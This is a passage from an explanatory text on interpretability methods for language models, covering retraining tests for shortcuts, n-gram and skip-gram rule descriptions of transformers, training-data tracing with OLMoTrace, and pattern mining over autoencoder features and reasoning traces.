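Retraining tests whether the pattern in the training data caused the behaviour. The analyst removes the pattern, or rebalances the data so that the pattern no longer predicts the label, then trains a new model and repeats the edits. The result supports a causal role for the pattern if the effect of the removal edits falls to about that of the control edits while accuracy on other inputs stays about the same. The analyst should compare these models with models retrained after an equally large random change to the data, using at least three training runs of each because results vary between runs.

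McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained their four models. The models then generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs barely changed (84.4% against 84.1%). To check whether the new models had memorised the sentence templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data and tested on those. BERT did well on some of them but scored 0% on one group of passive sentences, where it seems to have learned another bad rule, that a passive first sentence never implies the second.

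Other attempts have had smaller effects. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to FEVER claims that contained a giveaway phrase but not the label that usually goes with it. This lowered the weighted share of refuted claims among those with "did not" from 83% to 35%, close to the one-third expected if the three labels were equally common. BERT's accuracy on the newly written pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on the ordinary development set fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Apparently, either single phrases in the claims explain only part of the failure or reweighting is too weak to fix it.

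Ravuru and Srivastava reweighted the data and trained BERT alongside a simple model that saw only the nine MNLI patterns BERT had relied on, to discourage BERT from learning them. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. On CivilComments, they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments rose from 59% to 72%. On the sentiment data, where no pattern had passed the removal test, the same treatment made almost no difference (92.07% against 91.85%), as one would expect.

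Retraining a model without a pattern may leave accuracy unchanged even if the original model relied on that pattern. For example, if the analyst deletes "!!!" from the training data, the new model may learn to use capital letters instead and make the same predictions. Retraining produces a different model, so it can't replace testing edits on the original one.

Alice's plan to remove the punctuation from her training data therefore skips the step that would show whether the plan makes sense. Also, unless she strips the punctuation from new comments too, some will contain "!!!", which the new classifier was not trained on, so its output on them will be unpredictable. Rebalancing is safer because "!!!" stays in the data but no longer predicts the tone.

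An analyst who can't retrain the model can remove much of a shortcut's effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use an auxiliary model to write versions of each input that differ only in the shortcut, then take a weighted average of the language model's predictions for them. Their best method came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data. They also prove that the ideal weights depend on the training distribution, so in general an analyst can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone.

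## Frequent patterns as descriptions of language models

Alice's classifier has two possible answers, so an analyst can easily check whether an edit changes its answer. A language model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, after each token it reads. Before summarising such a model with patterns from its training data, an analyst needs to know how much of its behaviour those patterns can account for.

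Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of information from those tokens. A head can therefore connect two words that are far apart, much as a pattern with gaps does.

### Rules built from counts

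Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with simple rules built from n-gram counts in their training data. The main model has 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-4. A 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The simplest rules use the last few tokens as they stand. One story that Nguyen kept out of the training data is about a rhinoceros named Roxy and contains the words "Roxy loved to". In the training data, "loved to" occurs 546,806 times and "loved to climb" 2,524 times, so the rule for "loved to" gives "climb" a probability of

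2,524 / 546,806 = 0.46%

The rule predicts "play" because it is the most common token after "loved to". The transformer also predicted "play". The story continued with "climb", so both were wrong, but this still counts as a match because Nguyen compares the rule with the model, not with the story.

Other rules skip tokens. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows the whole phrase and another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third counts what follows "the", then any one token, then "dog", which is like a mined pattern with a gap of exactly one token. With up to seven tokens of context there are 610 different rules. (Nguyen gives 378, which seems to leave out most of the shorter ones.)

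### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

For each context, Nguyen computes every rule's prediction and picks the rule whose prediction is closest to the model's.

| Next token | Model | Rule: "the tired dog" | Rule: "dog" | Rule: "the", any token, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slept | 60% | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| barked | 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| ran | 10% | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Largest difference from the model | | 20 points | 40 points | 15 points |

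The last rule is the closest, so it becomes the description of the model in this context. Its top token is "slept", the same as the model's.

The rule chosen by this method had the same top token as the model for 79% of tokens in TinyStories and 68% in Wikipedia. These figures measure how well the rules describe predictions the model has already made, because the method needs the model's prediction to choose a rule. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations.

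To predict what the model will do, an analyst has to choose the rule without running the model. Nguyen's baseline always uses the longest ending of the context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training data. It agrees with the model much less often than rules chosen by running the model.

| Rules allowed (up to seven tokens) | Rules to choose from | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
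| Longest ending found in the training data | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any unbroken ending | 8 | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Each token kept or dropped | 128 | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Each token kept, dropped or replaced by "any token" | 610 | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Part of the rise from top to bottom comes from having more chances to match. A set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token probability 1, would always agree with the model without describing what it has learned. Nguyen acknowledges this and shows that the rules also get closer to the model's full set of probabilities. On TinyStories, the average largest difference in probability falls from 56 percentage points with one token of context to 17 with seven. That helps, but adding rules can never increase the distance to the closest one. A useful control would be to match the same rules against the model's prediction for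 an unrelated context and measure how often they agree by chance.

Still, the match is too good to be mostly luck. The TinyStories model's top prediction is correct for only 69.6% of tokens, so the rule and the model must predict the same wrong token at least 9% of the time, as they did with "play".

The match with the rules hardly changed with model size. On Wikipedia it was about 68% for models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But these models are all tiny by current standards, and Nguyen expects the strongest language models to go well beyond such rules.

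### Frequency is a poor guide to which rules apply

The best-fitting rules are often infrequent. In the Roxy story, when Nguyen allowed only unbroken endings of the preceding text as contexts, the best-fitting ones ranged from a full stop, which occurs 3.3 million times in the training data, to a six-token phrase that occurs once. A list of the k most frequent patterns would include the full stop but omit the phrase.

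Nguyen trained the same model five times with the training data in a different order each time. Contexts on which the five models made similar predictions tended to be well described by a rule, even if they were rare. Frequency was a less reliable guide. Rules described very frequent contexts well, but among contexts of middling or low frequency they fitted some closely and others hardly at all. An analyst who can train a model several times could therefore use agreement between the runs as a filter, just as repeated clustering shows which patterns of abstract states are stable.

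The list of patterns that best describes a model also changes during training, even though the training data is the same. Early on, the model's predictions become more like those of the simple rules. Later they move away from rules that use up to four tokens but keep getting closer to rules that use six or seven. A list of common two-word phrases therefore describes a half-trained model better than a finished one.

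Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories until it overfitted, meaning it kept improving on the training stories while getting worse on new ones. Its predictions from short contexts got worse on both sets of stories, apparently because it was using its capacity to memorise long passages. Nguyen suggests using this decline as a signal to stop training, since detecting it requires no held-out data.

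Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same shift from short to long phrases in 1,418 saved versions of language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Some were not transformers, including one type of modern recurrent network, so the shift probably depends more on the task of predicting text than on attention.

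They also report that three simple measures explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar it is in meaning to the rest of the context. The 98% figure is the best case, and it concerns the probability of the word that actually came next, not the model's top choice. Most words in ordinary sentences are easy to predict, so a formula could track their probabilities very well and still fail on the few words that depend on knowing a fact or following an argument, which are often the ones an analyst cares about.

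### Rules read from the weights

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025) look for rules in a model's weights instead of counting patterns in its training data. They study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They train a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, then look for the earlier tokens that activate each of the autoencoder's features.

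Their simplest kind of rule is the skip-gram, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". If the text mentions a Canadian city and "speaks" comes later, "English" becomes more likely as the next word. The rules they extract describe when a feature turns on, rather than which word comes next. For example, one feature in the first layer turns on at "then" when "If" came earlier, as in "If that's his attitude, then".

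Two scores computed from the weights determine such a rule. The attention score measures how strongly the head at "then" attends to "If", and the value score measures how much "If" raises the feature once the head attends to it. For this feature the scores are 0.132 and 0.139.

In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders for the head's input have 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs, too many to list. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 partners with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores, which uses only the weights, or by how much each pair affects the feature on a small sample of text. The second ranking finds more of the feature's activity with fewer rules but also produces more false positives.

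To test the rules, they chose 100 features at random from each head. For each feature they took the 100 passages that activated it most strongly and 100 random passages that didn't activate it at all. (An appendix gives 150 of each.) They used some of the passages to choose the rules and others to test them. The rules predict that the feature is active if any of them matches the passage. Precision is the share of those predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the active passages that the rules match.

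They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, although they don't set a score that counts as "well". Later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less well. Rules for later layers are also harder to read because they can only name other features, whereas rules for the first layer can name words, since each input there stands for one token.

The test is also easier than it looks. A rule that ignored "If" and fired at every "then" would score almost as well as the correct one, because very few random passages end in "then". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their random passages rarely include near misses. Passages that end in "then" but have no "If" would be a much better test of whether the first half of the rule matters.

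Even if every rule were right, there would be too many for anyone to read. With 2,048 features per head and 144 heads, 100 rules per feature would come to about 29 million rules for the attention heads of a very small model.

### Rules about absence and counts

Another first-layer feature turns on at "com" when "://" came earlier, so it seems to mark the end of a web address. It turns on much more weakly if the passage also contains "twitter". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature depends on a word not being there.

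This happens because attention weights must add up to 1. At "com", the attention score is higher for "twitter" (0.097) than for "://" (0.079), but "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature (a value score of −0.007, against 0.119 for "://"). Suppose that "://" normally gets 70% of the head's attention, but only 25% when "twitter" is present and takes 65%. The feature then receives about a third of its usual input, even though both parts of the skip-gram are still in the text.

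Friedman and colleagues give three different figures for how common absence rules are. Their abstract reports them in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer, their introduction in over a third, and their results section in the majority. A per-layer plot in the appendix shows the share rising in higher layers, which mostly explains the differences. The two smaller figures refer to the first layer, and the majority refers to all layers together. A first-layer share slightly above a third would fit both smaller figures.

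All three may overstate how much absence matters in practice. Friedman and colleagues count a feature if any input feature has a higher attention score than the one in the skip-gram and a value score below zero. This test is not hard to pass with 24,576 candidates, and "twitter" passes it with a value score of almost exactly zero. Only 5% to 25% of passages that contain a skip-gram also contain the distracting feature. The better evidence is that the first-layer features became weaker when they added the distracting word to the beginning of passages, and weaker still when they added more copies.

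Counting rules are the third kind, and Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples. One feature in the first layer tends to be stronger when the word "games" appears several times. A head can count by always giving some attention to a fixed token, such as the start of the text. Suppose the fixed token attracts as much attention as four copies of "games". One copy then gets 20% of the attention, two get 33% and four get 50%. If the feature turns on only above 30%, it needs at least two copies.

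A frequent-pattern miner can find the subsequence "://", then "com", but it can't find that "twitter" is an exception. Suppose that 10,000 passages contain "://" and later "com", that 1,000 of them also contain "twitter", and that the feature is active only in the other 9,000. If the analyst mines the active passages, the subsequence has 100% support, but no pattern in the list includes "twitter", because frequent patterns contain only tokens that are present.

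Adding items to a sequence never removes a subsequence it already contains. Any subsequence pattern can therefore express "at least two copies of 'games'", but not "no 'twitter'", "fewer than two copies" or "more opening brackets than closing ones". A longer list of patterns or a lower minimum support doesn't remove this limitation.

It does help to take all the passages that contain the skip-gram and compare those that activate the feature with those that don't. In the example, "twitter" occurs in every passage that doesn't activate the feature and in none that do. The same approach works with a model's predictions in place of features. Both uses require that the analyst has already found the main rule and that the data includes enough exceptions.

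### Searching the whole training corpus

The indexes that count phrases in a whole training corpus can also predict text. *Infini-gram* finds the longest ending of a passage that also occurs in a corpus of 360 billion tokens and checks which token came next there. This method predicted the right token at 47% of positions in human-written documents, compared with 29% when it could use only the last four tokens.

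That result measures how repetitive text is, not what a model has learned, and the two can differ. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave the correct token a very low probability, the longest match still predicted it more than 20% of the time. Llama-2 may not have trained on the same text, but this suggests that a strong model can miss regularities that a simple count would find.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a model's output. OLMo is a family of language models with public training data, and the largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. When a user asks where a response came from, OLMoTrace finds every passage in the response that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It then keeps the most distinctive passages, up to 23 for a response of 458 tokens, and shows up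 to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace measures how distinctive a phrase is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and ranks the lowest products first. This favours long phrases made of rare words, whereas ranking patterns by support favours short, common ones. When Liu and colleagues ranked phrases by length instead, the retrieved documents were less relevant to the model's response.

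Liu and colleagues give the example of a correct answer to a mathematics competition problem. One line of the answer calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and it occurs word for word in the data from the last stage of OLMo's training. The model might well have produced the line without that document, since the calculation is routine and many textbooks contain the same formula. They warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true.

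Some of the text that shapes an output may not match it at all. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports an experiment with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular prediction. Among the ten most influential sentences for each prediction about a fact, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a country and its capital, and 66% mentioned only one. Influence functions are approximations, so these shares are uncertain, but a search for the full phrase would miss most of those sentences.

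Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but far worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match into short pieces that also occur in many other programs.

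A match between a phrase in a model's response and its training data is good evidence that the phrase was available to the model, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that the model came up with the idea itself. To find out whether a training document influenced a response, an analyst would have to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for every phrase.

### Mining features and reasoning traces

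Researchers have also begun to count recurring patterns inside transformers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for pairs of autoencoder features that occur in the same document more often than expected by chance. The search ranks pairs by a version of lift and ignores their order. In one collection of training data for chat models, it found an unexpected link between mathematics and hope that a language model missed when asked to suggest correlations. This is a good way to discover oddities in a dataset, but it does not show whether a model trained on that data connects the two subjects.

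*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a minimum support to the parts of a model. For each input, the method selects the components that matter most to the answer, for example the top 10%. A component belongs to the circuit for a task if it appears in at least a chosen share of these selections, which is the minimum support. A component that matters for every task also meets this threshold, like "and" in a list of frequent phrases, so the analyst has to compare tasks.

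Autoencoder features also tend to miss rare concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that an autoencoder with 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to have its own feature. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably need an autoencoder with about a billion features. A miner that uses these features as labels can't find patterns involving concepts that have no feature.

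The closest match to DeepSeer's traces comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, collected 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to give each sentence one of eight labels, such as "analyze", "explore", "implement", "verify" and "monitor" (keeping track of progress). They then ranked short runs of labels by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a run is present helps in guessing which kind of model wrote the text.

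The top pattern on the list was "explore" followed by "monitor", which is typical of reasoning models. Part of this is due to length. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 9,250 tokens per problem and GPT-4o wrote 690, so most runs of labels will be more common in DeepSeek-R1's text. Shares of tokens are a fairer comparison. Exploration took up 9% of DeepSeek-R1's text and under 3% of GPT-4o's, so the models also differ in style.

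The labels are imperfect too, since GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 86% of sentences. If its mistakes were independent, both labels in a pair would be right about three quarters of the time.

Li and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts from the labels whether an answer is correct. Moving from exploring to monitoring was the strongest predictor of a correct answer, and a large share of exploration was the strongest predictor of an incorrect one. They present these as diagnostic associations, and as with the coding agents, problem difficulty could explain much of them.

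Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, went a step further and tried to use the patterns. They labelled 3,376 reasoning traces from two related models on programming tasks with eight kinds of action, and had language models and human annotators judge whether each trace was valid. They then compared the support of each pattern in the two groups. These are two of the patterns for the smaller model when it wrote programs:

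| Pattern | Support in valid traces | Support in invalid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Verify, plan the code, verify again | 46.6% | 19.6% |
| Alternate between recalling knowledge and designing a solution | 15.9% | 56.4% |

The first row is stronger evidence than the second. Invalid traces averaged 14,925 tokens, compared with 8,598 for valid traces, so they had more chances to contain any given pattern. Length could explain some of the difference in the second row but not the difference in the first, where the pattern is more common in the shorter traces.

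Some of the link between the pattern and invalid reasoning may also come from the definition of "invalid". A trace could count as invalid for containing unnecessary detours, and going back and forth between recall and design is likely to look like a detour.

Yin and colleagues next added advice based on the patterns to the models' instructions. The share of problems solved rose in all 16 combinations of task and model, by 0.2 to 7 percentage points. They didn't try equally long advice that had nothing to do with the patterns, so any sensible advice might have helped. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to individual patterns.

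They also tried stopping a model when the bad patterns appeared and asking for its answer. This cut token use by 30% to 69% but lowered the share of problems solved by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Some of the stopped traces would have reached the right answer, so the patterns did not reliably mark reasoning that was bound to fail.
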